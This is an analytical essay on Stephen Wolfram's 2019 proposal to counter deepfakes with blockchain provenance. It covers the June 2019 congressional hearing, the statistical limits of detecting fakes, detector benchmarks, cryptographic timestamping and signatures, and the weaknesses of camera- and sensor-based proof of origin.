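# Stephen Wolfram's 2019 essay "A Few Thoughts about Deep Fakes"

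## The essay and the congressional hearing that prompted it

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen. In June 2019 Stephen Wolfram argued in *A Few Thoughts about Deep Fakes* that no program will be able to tell whether an arbitrary picture is fake from the picture alone. He proposed instead storing evidence of real pictures' origins on a public ledger to prove that they are real.

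Wolfram founded and runs Wolfram Research, which makes the mathematics software Mathematica and the question-answering site Wolfram|Alpha. Much of his research, including the book *A New Kind of Science*, is about how simple rules can produce complicated behaviour, and the essay draws on that research.

Someone from the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, contacted Wolfram about a hearing on deepfakes. He couldn't attend, but the conversation got him thinking, and he posted some notes on his website on 12 June 2019, the day before the hearing. He doesn't say who contacted him or whether the committee wanted him as a witness. The notes contain no experiments, proofs or numbers on how well any detector works, so a reader can check them only by thinking through the reasoning or looking at what has happened since.

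### From face swaps to a public ledger

Wolfram begins by noting that people have altered photographs since photography began, at first by hand and by the 1990s with programs such as Photoshop. A convincing result took skill, and a shadow falling the wrong way could reveal the edit. With enough work, film-makers could also alter video, for instance by mapping key points on one face onto another. By 2019 neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting large arrays of numbers) had automated this work. A face-swapping network fits a model to one face and then applies it to another.

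Most such systems at the time used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. If the generator's early faces have mismatched earrings, the discriminator learns to reject such faces, and the generator adjusts until the earrings match. The discriminator then has to find another flaw, perhaps in the teeth, and the process repeats for many rounds.

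Wolfram thought a person could still spot the fakes of 2019 without much trouble. Because engineering tweaks and faster computers kept improving the fakes, he expected that people would be unable to tell them from the real thing "within a modest amount of time".

Wolfram doubts that software can reliably detect deep fakes, because a GAN already contains a detector and its training aims to continue until that detector fails. A researcher may well find a feature that the GAN has missed, such as whether the writing in the background is readable. But the forger can add that feature to the training, and after that it no longer works as a test. Wolfram allows an exception for scenes that contain a computation too elaborate for a neural network to imitate, so he suggests a necktie with a live computation on it. Such scenes are rare in ordinary life, so he doesn't think the exception makes detectors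 reliable in general.

That leaves provenance, the record of who made a file, when, where and with what device, and how it changed afterwards. Wolfram wants to build this record from parts the internet already uses.

The basic part is the cryptographic hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file and that changes completely if any bit of the file changes. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba in base-16 notation, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has a photograph can compute its hash in the same way, but can't recover the photograph from the hash alone, so the hash can be published without revealing the picture.

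Wolfram would publish the hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep and in which each block of entries contains the hash of the block before. Say block 10 holds the hash of a photograph. If a forger swaps in a different hash, block 10's own hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in block 11. The forger would have to rebuild block 11 and every later block, and get the other computers to accept the new version. This is very hard, though not impossible, as Wolfram implies when he writes that data on a blockchain can never be changed. How hard it is depends on how many independent parties keep copies.

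A hash on a ledger shows that a picture existed by a certain date, but not who made it. Wolfram turns to digital signatures to establish the maker. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a file, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Wolfram Research's *New in 13 Cryptography Blockchains NFTs* (2021) gives a minimal example in which one command signs the text "Hello there" with the private key and another checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if any letter of the text is changed.

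A public key is only a number, so an impostor can publish one and claim it belongs to a newspaper. A certificate authority is an organisation that people trust to confirm that a key belongs to a particular person, company or device. When a browser opens a bank's website, it relies on such an authority to confirm that the key it has received is the bank's. Wolfram would use the same arrangement for photographers and their pictures.

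Wolfram would add readings from the surroundings, such as nearby Wi-Fi networks and air pressure, to show where a picture comes from, since a forger would struggle to make them all agree. Image viewers would check everything automatically and warn the user if something didn't match, much as browsers do with websites. Wolfram ends the essay by predicting that the old internet taunt "pics or it didn't happen" will become "if it's not on the blockchain it didn't happen".

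### Two versions, and a business interest

*Scientific American* published a lightly edited version of the essay, *A Few Thoughts about Deepfakes*, on its former blog network, with a photograph from the hearing at the top. The two versions differ on what neural networks can't do, so it matters which one is quoted. On his own site, Wolfram writes that a "standard" neural net basically has no chance of faking a display of elaborate computation; the magazine version omits the word "standard". He also writes on his site that a network might manage something that looks like a splash of water, but that getting one particular splash right would be "vastly harder". In the magazine version, he writes that a typical network won't get the details right.

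The magazine text is more careful in one place, adding "at least for now" where Wolfram expects neural networks to model ordinary scenes well enough to fool other neural networks. All three changes express more confidence that neural networks have limits. The version on his own site makes a weaker claim about those limits, and it is fairer to judge him by that version.

Neither version mentions that Wolfram's company was in the blockchain business. According to Wolfram Blockchain Labs' *Powering blockchain technologies with computational intelligence*, Wolfram Research started its first blockchain project in mid-2014, combined its blockchain efforts into one unit in the fall of 2017, and turned that unit into Wolfram Blockchain Labs four months later. In March 2019, Enterprise Times' *Wolfram Blockchain Labs to integrate ARK ecosystem* described the Labs as a subsidiary that was connecting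 its software to a blockchain called ARK.

The company's programming language also had blockchain tools. Wolfram Research's *BlockchainPut* (2018) documents a function that adds data to the company's own blockchain. Version 12 of the language, which Wolfram launched on 16 April 2019, could read from and write to blockchains, as Wolfram Research's *Blockchain* advertises. Wolfram was therefore recommending a kind of technology that his company sold tools for, which neither version of the essay mentions. This doesn't make his argument wrong, and the essay doesn't recommend any particular blockchain.

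### The hearing of 13 June 2019

The committee met with four witnesses on a Thursday morning. Olivia Beavers (2019), in *House Intel to take first major deep dive into threat of 'deepfakes'*, called it one of the first congressional hearings specifically on deepfakes. Fake footage of Mark Zuckerberg had spread on Instagram the day before, according to PBS NewsHour's *'Deepfakes,' manipulated videos under scrutiny by House committee* (2019).

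*National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), the House Intelligence Committee's official transcript of the hearing, opens with the chairman, Adam Schiff, playing clips. In one, a cloned voice deceived a journalist's mother. Another put Senator Elizabeth Warren's face on the comedian Kate McKinnon. Schiff then showed four portraits, all of them fake, and asked whether anyone could pick out the fakes.

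David Doermann, a professor at the University at Buffalo, had managed the media forensics programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, until the previous year. He told the committee that some tools could identify deepfakes reliably, but only because the people developing deepfakes had concentrated on fooling the eye and had not yet tried to cover their traces. He expected this to change, partly because some of the mechanisms that create fake content also hide the evidence. He was more pessimistic about people's ability to spot fakes themselves than Wolfram had been a day earlier. When Schiff asked whether AI could already produce a video that the naked eye can't tell from a real one, Doermann said yes, at least for a video seen in isolation.

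Doermann's account of the race between forgers and detectors is close to Wolfram's, and it carries some weight because he had started the government's own programme. He said he could tell with high confidence whether a particular video was fake, perhaps in 15 or 20 minutes, but that it was difficult to do this for everything people post. Schiff pressed him on whether a day would come when the best anyone could offer was a percentage, such as a 75% likelihood of forgery. Doermann thought that experts would eventually try every technique they had on some files and still be unsure. He and Wolfram agreed that detection would get harder, but Doermann, who had tried it himself, was more optimistic about how much a detector could still do in 2019.

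Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, also doubted automatic filters. She said the technology couldn't yet detect deepfakes well enough to block them in advance, and she did not think it ever would, given the arms race. US law largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and she wanted to make that protection depend on reasonable moderation.

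Citron's main example was Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist whose face someone had put into a pornographic video. The video spread across India along with her home address and rape threats, and she withdrew from online platforms for months. A ledger of authentic photographs would probably have done little for Ayyub. Citron similarly said that detection doesn't help a person much if a deepfake sex video comes up in every search for their name and the platform refuses to remove it. Wolfram's essay deals with viewers who want to know what is real and doesn't address this kind of harm.

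Citron also explained the liar's dividend, a term she and the law professor Bobby Chesney had coined for the benefit a wrongdoer gets from being able to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Wolfram's closing slogan could add to that benefit, because a politician caught on an unregistered video could quote it in his own defence.

Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, had more faith in detection than any other witness. He suggested that the large platforms develop and share detection tools, and later that academics lead in writing open technical standards for judging whether something is synthetic.

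Clint Watts, a researcher at the Foreign Policy Research Institute who studied influence campaigns on social media, came closest to Wolfram's position. He asked the government to work with companies on "digital verification signatures designating the date, time, and physical origination of content". He makes the same recommendation in his written statement, Watts (2019), *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, and adds that time stamping would help people judge whether content is authentic. The statement doesn't mention blockchains.

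Blockchain registries came up in an exchange between Watts and Representative Jim Himes. Watts had recalled false reports in 2016 of trouble at Incirlik, an air base in Turkey, and had said the government should respond to such reports by turning on the cameras and showing that nothing is happening. Himes objected that a forger could fake the feed between the camera and the screen. Watts replied that this was why he wanted digital verification of date, time and location, including for live footage, so that news agencies could check it. He said some blockchain registries were already in development, though the technology was "not quite there yet", and he deferred to the other witnesses on the technical side.

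Watts's proposal has much in common with Wolfram's. Both men wanted to authenticate real footage at its source, along with its time and place, and both brought up blockchains. But Wolfram's scheme also checks the creator's identity, backed by a certificate authority, while Watts left identity out of his list and argued in his written statement for protecting the anonymity of accounts that post authentic content. Watts wanted the government involved from the start, whereas Wolfram gives it no role. Wolfram also explains the mechanics in much more detail, including the hashes, the sensor readings and the checks inside the image viewer.

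Nothing suggests that either man got the idea from the other. The 79-page transcript never mentions Wolfram or his essay, and if companies were already building blockchain registries, the idea was in circulation before either man raised it. Doermann said he disliked the word "authentication" because everything that goes online gets modified in some way.

Wolfram testified in Congress that month, but on a different subject and in the Senate rather than the House. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), the official record of a hearing on 25 June 2019, lists him as a witness on how internet platforms select what their users see. In *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet*, Wolfram wrote that he had done something like this only once before, at a small Senate hearing in 2003 about the ideas in *A New Kind of Science*.

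## Why Wolfram thinks no program can spot every fake

Wolfram thinks machine-made pictures don't naturally have a statistical oddity that software could learn to spot, because developers train image generators to reproduce the statistics of real images as faithfully as possible. Any oddity a detector could use is a mistake that training is meant to remove. This is the idea behind his two more specific points, that a GAN contains its own detector and that a forger can train away any telltale feature someone finds.

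The point about GANs is dated, since many leading generators are now diffusion models. To train one, developers add noise to real pictures in many small steps, and a neural network learns to reverse the steps. The network can then turn pure noise into a picture that nobody took. Unlike GAN training, this process doesn't use a second network to detect fakes. But its goal is also to match the statistics of real images, so Wolfram's main argument still applies.

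Even for GANs, the built-in detector's failure to find a difference between real and generated pictures doesn't mean that there is none, because the detector is only one network of limited size. GANs do tend to leave identifiable traces in their pictures, as Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) note in their survey of earlier work in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*.

The arms race can also happen without GANs, because a forger can test fakes against any detector they can access. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that use a detector's verdicts to find its weaknesses. They cite research in which attacks often pushed the share of deepfakes caught below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. Defenders can also learn from the attacks. When the Microsoft team trained a detector on the attackers' images,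 the success rate of one type of attack fell from 41% to 2%. Wolfram describes only the forger's side of this race. Detectors keep improving after a fake is published, so a fake that passes at first may be caught later.

### How much real and fake pictures overlap

An arms race between fakes and detectors could go on forever without either side winning. To show that detectors must lose, Wolfram would need a limit that applies to every possible detector, and there is such a limit in statistics.

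Suppose half the pictures are real and half are fake, and a detector knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given picture. The best it can do is name the likelier source, and it errs whenever the picture came from the other one. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, adds up these errors for AI-written text, and the same sum works for pictures. The lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − TV)

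where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. To compute it, take the difference between the two probabilities for every possible picture, ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the total. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no picture could come from both.

Suppose a detector checks only whether a person's earrings match, which they do in 90% of real portraits and 70% of fakes. The probabilities of matching and mismatched earrings each differ by 0.2 between real portraits and fakes, so TV is half of 0.4, or 0.2, and the formula gives an error rate of 40%. The best rule is to call portraits with matching earrings real and those with mismatched earrings fake. It rejects 10% of the real portraits and accepts 70% of the fakes, which averages to a 40% error rate.

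Wolfram is right that no program will judge every picture correctly. A detector that never errs needs a TV of exactly 1, and TV is below 1 because a camera and a generator can both produce the same picture, such as an all-black frame. But his claim is weak, since at a TV of 0.98 the best detector errs only 1% of the time. Detection becomes hopeless only as TV approaches 0, and the formula doesn't imply that it will.

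There is even some reason to expect the opposite for large pictures. A month before Wolfram's essay, Agarwal and Varshney (2019) treated the problem as a statistical test in *Limits of Deepfake Detection*. They show that the best detector's error is at most (1 − d²)^(n/2), where d is the total variation distance for a single pixel and n is the number of pixels. With a million pixels and d = 0.01, this bound is about 2 in 10²². With d = 0.001 it is 0.61, which is worse than a coin toss, so the bound is useless. A GAN would have to be extremely accurate to make d that small. But the calculation treats pixels as independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so a million of them provide far less evidence than a million independent pixels would.

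Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about how the contest between generators and detectors will end. Aczel and colleagues prove that if a generator matches the distribution of real images exactly (a total variation distance of 0), no detector can do better than always guessing whichever class is more common. They forecast, but don't prove, that generators will reach this point, and their experiments offer little support for the forecast.

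In those experiments, the team trained a diffusion model on each of 19 collections of small images, from handwritten digits to photographs of food, and then trained six detectors on each model's output. The best detector was right between 94% and 100% of the time, depending on the collection. When the team raised the resolution of one collection of medical images from 32 to 128 pixels a side, all the detectors became very accurate, apparently because the generator reproduced fine detail poorly. But the task was easy, because each detector was tested on fakes from the same generator it had trained on.

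Bai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?*, argue that generated pictures still differ enough from real ones to be detected. Their detector hides part of a picture, has a generator fill in the missing part and compares the result with the original. This relies on a generator restoring its own pictures better than real ones. They assume that the generator assigns its own pictures a higher log-probability than real ones, by an average of Δ. If the absolute value of that log-probability never exceeds M, TV is at least Δ/M, so there is always some difference for a detector to use.

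But they assume without proof that the gap Δ is above zero, and it would be zero for a perfect generator. So the papers don't really conflict, because their conclusions rest on different assumptions about whether generators become perfect.

Bai and colleagues also found that a detector works much better when it uses the same model that made the fakes. They set the detector to catch 95% of the fakes and counted how many real pictures it wrongly flagged. It flagged 10.8% of them when it used the model that had made the fakes, and 67.8% when it used that same model on fakes from OpenAI's DALL-E. Someone checking a picture from the internet usually doesn't know which generator might have made it.

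### Detectors tested on fakes in circulation

The theory leaves open how far apart real and fake pictures are today, so how well detectors work on the fakes people actually share has to be tested. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images from news sites, fact-checkers and social media, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers included a fake only if they had evidence about that particular image, such as its creator's admission or the unedited original. The team didn't use any detector to choose the images because doing so would have biased the test.

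They tested 24 detectors of three kinds: networks built only to classify images, language models adapted for image forensics, and general-purpose AI models that accept pictures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photographs accepted as real, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detectors | Fakes caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
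|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (average of 10) | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| Forensic language models (average of 6) | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| General-purpose models (average of 8) | 52% | 6% | 73% |
| Best single model, Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60% | 2% | 79% |

One image classifier that had averaged 95% on eight other benchmarks scored 61% on this one. Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. No detector both accepted the original photograph and rejected the edited one.

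The general-purpose models did best partly because they used more than the picture's appearance. One flagged a fake of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. When Yu and colleagues cropped out the surrounding text and labels, these models' detection rate on the affected fakes fell by an average of 13 percentage points. This fits Wolfram's view that the bits of an image aren't enough, though it also suggests that a program with wide knowledge of the world can do better than he allowed for. The scores may be a little too high because the models might have seen some of the fakes before, or a little too low because the team ran them with little or no step-by-step reasoning.

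Detectors did better in some other tests. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (November 2026) reports a detector with an average balanced accuracy of 93.7% over 24 test sets, against at most 88.0% for earlier ones. Most of the detectors in that comparison also got clearly worse on images that platforms had compressed and resized. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on a collection of deepfakes that people had shared on social media in 2024. High averages are good evidence that TV is well above 0 for many kinds of fake, but they are weaker evidence about the next fake in the news, as the classifier that fell from 95% to 61% shows.

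Schnell points out, writing about student essays, that even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are fake. A detector with Gemini's results would catch 60 of them and wrongly flag about 155 of the 9,900 real ones, so most of the pictures it flagged would be real. Young and colleagues put the accuracy of good detectors at around 95% when nobody is trying to fool them, but warn that people will trust such detectors more, which makes the fakes they miss more harmful.

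### Rule 30 and the live tie

Wolfram bases his exception to all this on computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running every step. An irreducible process has no formula like the one that, in simple cases, directly gives a planet's position a thousand years from now.

His usual examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step, with each cell looking only at itself and its neighbours. In the one he calls Rule 30, every cell is 0 or 1, and the new value is

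left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Starting from a single 1 with 0s on both sides, the first four rows are:

```
   1
  111
 11001
1101111
```

The third cell of the last row is 0 because the cell above it and that cell's left neighbour are both 1, and 1 XOR 1 is 0. The rule fits on one line, but the pattern soon looks random, and Wolfram thinks the way to find row 1,000 is to compute the 999 rows before it.

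An image generator can produce something that looks like Rule 30, but it isn't built to compute each row from the one above. A viewer who knows the rule can check the rows and will probably find mistakes. That is why Wolfram would put a running cellular automaton on the tie.

An irreducible computation can still be easy to run. Anyone who knows the rule and the starting row can produce the correct pattern with a few lines of code, and checking the pattern takes about as much work as making it. A digital signature wouldn't have this weakness, because the forger lacks the key. Wolfram mentions signatures in the same passage, but his tie doesn't use one. He says that a neural network couldn't fake the pattern "at least on its own", and this qualification now matters a great deal. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways AI systems make images and video.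 A model can generate the pixels, or it can write code that a program then renders. An AI agent could combine the two by running Rule 30 exactly and placing the result on a generated tie. It would still have to get the folds and the lighting right, but that is an ordinary visual-effects job.

An easier attack is to swap the speaker's face or change the lip movements and leave the tie alone, so its pattern stays correct. Hiding the starting row doesn't help much, because anyone who can see a full row on the tie can compute the next.

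Wolfram's example from nature, splashing water, fails for a different reason. A neural network may be unable to reproduce one particular splash, but a forger only needs a splash that looks right, because viewers don't know exactly how the water started out and so can't check the details.

To protect a speaker, the pattern has to depend on both a secret key and what the speaker is saying or doing. A reader commenting under the essay proposed a tie whose pattern changes with the wearer's words, "like a live hash", but didn't include a key. If the pattern also depended on a key, a forger who changed the speech would need a new pattern and couldn't compute it. The pattern should also include the time, or someone could pass off an old recording as a new one.

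Researchers have since built similar systems that use lighting instead of clothes. In *Noise-Coded Illumination for Forensic and Photometric Video Analysis* (2025), Peter Michael, Abe Davis and colleagues at Cornell University make lamps flicker in a secret code, too faintly for people to notice. Anyone who has the code can take any video of the scene and recover a rough second version that shows the scene as the coded lamp lit it. If a forger has cut the video or pasted something in, the two versions don't match. The team found that the method worked in some outdoor settings and on people with different skin tones.

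*Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (2025), by Hadleigh Schwartz, Xia Zhou and colleagues at Columbia University, describes a system that links the light to the speech itself. Equipment at the venue condenses the speaker's identity and facial movements into 150 bits, secures them cryptographically and transmits them as modulated light that every recording captures. Software can then compare this signature with the face in the video. In tests on video datasets, the system separated real from falsified videos with a score of at least 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This comes much closer to the tie's purpose. But somebody has to install the lights beforehand, so neither system can help with a bystander's phone video of an unexpected event.

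### What counts as AI-generated

Wolfram returned to the subject in a livestream on 2 January 2026, when a viewer asked whether the law should require a watermark or similar mark on AI-generated pictures and videos. Wolfram (2026) called this "a slippery and hopeless slope". He doubts that anyone can define "AI-generated", an objection that has little to do with how well detectors work.

His first example is red-eye removal, which people have long used on flash photographs and which one could call an AI operation. An editor can then improve the skin tone and make the person look livelier, with no obvious point at which the photograph becomes AI-generated. Asking whether a human is behind a video doesn't settle whether it is AI-generated either. If software maps a person's face onto a dragon, the person really made the movements, but the dragon is presumably AI-generated.

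People who build and test detectors face the same problem. Yu and colleagues had to tell the general-purpose models what to count as fake, including AI enhancement but not ordinary cropping and compression. By that definition, a holiday photo edited with a flattering phone filter could count as fake. Young and colleagues expect that most media will eventually contain some AI alteration, and that cosmetic changes will be hard to distinguish from ones that alter the meaning.

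Wolfram thinks a narrower rule could work, in which the law requires a label on any video that shows the likeness of a real person, or something people could reasonably mistake for that person. He compares this to trademark law, under which courts already decide whether a name or logo is likely to cause confusion. That test is vague at the edges too, so vagueness can't be the only objection to a general labelling duty. The better argument for his rule is that it depends on whether viewers would be misled about who they are seeing, and courts have experience judging similar questions. The rule would apply to a face swap but not to the photograph with the missing vehicles, which misled people without showing anyone's likeness.

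Wolfram was more cautious about detection than he had been in 2019. He said that without external metadata, it is "a challenging thing to establish" whether a video shows what it is claimed to show.

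## The proposal to prove when, by whom and where a picture was taken

If software can't determine whether a picture is real, the photographer has to provide evidence from outside the picture. Wolfram's scheme tries to prove that a picture existed by a certain time, that it didn't exist before another time, who made it, and where. The first proof is solid, but the others depend on whether a forger controls the device that makes the record, which a ledger can't show.

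### The latest date

The hash that Wolfram would post to a blockchain proves the latest date the picture could have been taken, because nobody can compute the hash without having the picture. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, give the general principle that one can show a document existed before some moment by causing an event that depends on the document and that other people can observe.

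As that date suggests, the idea doesn't need a blockchain. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted a digital equivalent of the inventor's lab notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. If a company kept dated copies of its clients' documents, it could read them, and a client could bribe it to backdate one. Clients can keep their documents private by sending the company only a hash. To deal with bribery, Haber and Stornetta have the company link its certificates together.

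Suppose Alice's photograph gets certificate 41, which contains the time, her client number, the photograph's hash and some data from certificate 40. Bob is the next client, so his certificate 42 contains Alice's hash. The company can't later insert a forged document between them, because Bob already holds a certificate that follows directly from Alice's. Anyone who doubts Alice's date can ask Bob for his certificate, then ask the client after Bob, and so on. The company could cheat only by inventing a chain of false certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

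Haber and Stornetta also describe a version without a company. The document's hash selects k other users, effectively at random, and each of them signs the hash and the time. A forger who wants a false date needs a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If a fraction ε of the users is dishonest, finding one takes about (1/ε)^k attempts, or about 10²⁴ when half the users are dishonest and k = 80.

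A year later, Bayer and colleagues made the linked version easier to check. They hash the hashes in pairs and repeat until a single number is left, which they suggest printing in a newspaper advertisement. Many libraries keep old newspapers, so nobody can change the number afterwards without being noticed. With a million documents, each owner needs to store only about 20 other hashes to show that their document contributed to the printed number.

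OpenTimestamps, which the programmer Peter Todd announced in 2016, does much the same with Bitcoin's blockchain in place of the newspaper. A server merges users' hashes and records the result in one Bitcoin transaction, which makes the service cheap enough to offer for free. A few hours later, each user can get a complete proof that lists the steps from their file's hash to a Bitcoin block. Anyone with a copy of the blockchain can repeat the steps, so the server can't fake a date, though it can go offline. Todd thinks the times on Bitcoin's blocks are very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day.

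This part of Wolfram's proposal already existed as free software when he wrote the essay. A blockchain is a good place to publish the hashes because the record then doesn't depend on any one company staying honest or in business.

A timestamp proves only that the file existed by that time. Todd imagines someone whose colleague now denies what he wrote in a chat a year ago. A timestamped log wouldn't prove what the colleague wrote, because anyone who foresaw the dispute could have timestamped two conflicting logs. A forger could likewise register fake pictures of several politicians taking bribes and later reveal whichever one became useful. The hashes hide the pictures, so nobody would notice the unused ones. A timestamp is therefore most convincing when a forger would have had little time and couldn't have known in advance what to fake. A photograph of a train crash is decent evidence if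 someone registers it ten minutes after the crash, but registering it a year later proves almost nothing about the crash.

### The earliest date

Wolfram also wants to prove that a picture isn't older than its owner claims. He suggests mixing the hash of the newest block into the picture's hash. Nobody can predict a block's hash before the block exists, so the combined hash must be newer than the block. The picture itself could still be older, because anyone can add a new block's hash to an old picture. Kidnappers use the same idea when they photograph a hostage with today's newspaper, but they avoid this problem because the newspaper is in front of the camera.

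Suppose that on Monday a forger makes a fake picture of a collapsed bridge. On Wednesday at 12:00 a new block appears on the blockchain. The forger adds the block's hash to Monday's file, hashes the two together and posts the result, which enters the ledger at 12:20. If the blocks' times are accurate, anyone can confirm that somebody computed the combined hash between 12:00 and 12:20 on Wednesday. This dates the hash but not the picture, which is two days older. Wolfram's reasoning would wrongly date the picture to those twenty minutes too.

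Haber and Stornetta had pointed out 28 years earlier that if any time can pass between making a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only that nobody has backdated the document. The one solution they saw was to make stamping part of the act of creation. Their example is a telephone switch that can't process a call without linking information from the previous call.

A camera could similarly fetch the newest block's hash, combine it with the data from the image sensor as the shutter opens, and immediately sign the result with a key that it uses for nothing else. The forger then couldn't get a Wednesday signature for Monday's file. But this works only if the camera can't sign imported files, so the proof depends mostly on the camera's security. The blockchain still helps if the camera's clock is wrong.

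Wolfram claimed less in his livestream of January 2026. He started to say that data on a blockchain could validate that a video "really was", broke off, and said that it could at least show that the video existed before the entry was made. In his example, someone insists that a video was made today, but the ledger shows that it already existed last week. This would help against people who pass off old footage as new. He didn't mention the newest block's hash again.

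### The author

A digital signature backed by a certificate authority shows that somebody used a particular key on a particular file. Wolfram writes that it "validates who created" the image, which goes a little too far. Bob can download Alice's photograph, remove her signature and add his own. His valid signature proves only that he vouches for the file. If Alice registered a hash of the photograph first, the dates will at least show that she had it before he did.

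Anyone who steals Alice's key can sign fakes in her name until the certificate authority revokes her certificate (declares it invalid). Revocation also casts doubt on everything Alice signed honestly. Bayer and colleagues have a good solution, which is to timestamp each photograph together with its signature. A signature from before the theft then stays credible, since only Alice could have made it at that time. The thief can write any date into a new forgery but can't give it an old timestamp. This is probably the best reason to combine signatures with a public ledger, and Wolfram doesn't mention it.

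A forger may be able to get a fake picture signed without stealing the key. In August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed provenance data to media files. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several exposures into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he first used the flaw to get the Z6 III to sign a picture taken with a camera that had no certificate. He then used AI to generate an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw file format and passed it through the same mode, and the camera signed an exact digital copy of it.

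Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch. The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing pictures as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's online service. The pug picture also still passed the available checking tools, because by default they didn't look up whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack forced them to look, his pictures failed the check. Nikon couldn't change this default because other people maintain the tools. In August 2026 the service was still disabled, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

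Timestamps wouldn't have kept the honest Nikon users' signatures trustworthy, because the flaw was there from the first day and no signature predated it. Todd makes the related point that after a break-in, timestamps help to separate good records from bad ones only if you know when the intruder got in.

The Nikon case fits a general finding in Microsoft's January 2026 report, in which Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera or recorder can't provide high-confidence provenance. On most such devices the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes and signs the provenance record. Hardware can usually stop people from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using it. A valid signature then shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but the time, place and source in the record may all be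 false.

They consider secure enclaves essential. These are parts of the hardware that run their own code and store their own secrets, out of reach of the device's owner. An enclave signs whatever data reaches it, so the path from the image sensor has to be secure too. Phones are fairly well suited to this, because Android and iOS can both detect whether the owner has broken the system's protections, and can certify that the signing program is running unmodified. Personal computers are much harder to secure. Expensive cameras, such as those news photographers use, may contain secure chips, but simple ones generally don't.

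Camera makers are selling such systems to the news media anyway. In May, Canon (2026) announced one for its EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II cameras, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The system issues certificates and adds trusted timestamps. Under the C2PA standard, these timestamps come from a designated authority and don't need a blockchain.

Young and colleagues also point out that people in dangerous places may have no safe or reliable internet connection. Under Wolfram's scheme, a photographer in an internet blackout can't fetch the newest block's hash or post her own until the connection returns. Her pictures would have the weakest proof of when they were taken, though they may matter most.

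### The place

Wolfram notes that someone with enough access to a phone can make its GPS report a false location, so he wants the Wi-Fi and air-pressure readings, along with Bluetooth signals, the temperature, the sound level and the phone's movements. Software could check whether the movements obey the laws of mechanics and whether the weather matches public records. It could also check whether an aeroplane that was overhead cast a shadow, and whether the television in the background shows the right programme.

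By 2019, an app had been collecting such readings for two years. Guardian Project's *Combating "Fake News" With a Smartphone "Proof Mode"* (2017) describes software that hashes each photo or video, combines the hash with the GPS position, the Wi-Fi and mobile networks, the altitude and other data, and signs everything automatically. The software ran for months on cheap old phones without noticeably draining the battery. Starling Lab's *ProofMode Authentication* explains that the lab, a research centre at Stanford, later built the software into a modified version of the messaging app Signal.

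When the security expert Bruce Schneier recommended the app in *"Proof Mode" for your Smartphone Camera* (2017), the first commenter replied that he could sign any sensor readings he liked together with any picture he liked. This is also the main problem with Wolfram's cross-checks, which make a forger's work harder only if the forger can't choose the readings.

Take the check on movement. An accelerometer measures acceleration minus gravity, so a forger can choose any smooth path x(t) for an imaginary phone and calculate the readings as

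x″(t) − g

where x″ is the second derivative of the path and g is the acceleration due to gravity. After converting the result to the phone's own axes and adding a little noise, the forger has readings that obey the laws of mechanics by construction. Weather archives are public, so the temperature and pressure are no harder. A list of the Wi-Fi networks on a particular street takes more effort, but anyone who walks down the street can record one.

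It is easier for a forger to walk to the right place at the right time with a phone, record real readings and attach a fake picture than to simulate the readings. The recorded readings agree with each other, with the weather and with physics because they are real. Only checks that compare them with the picture can still expose the forgery, for example by finding a missing shadow or the wrong television programme, and a careful forger who was there knows what to include. Wolfram is right that more data makes forgery harder, and it will catch lazy forgers. But good simulations become easier to produce as software improves, and recording real readings on location already takes little effort.

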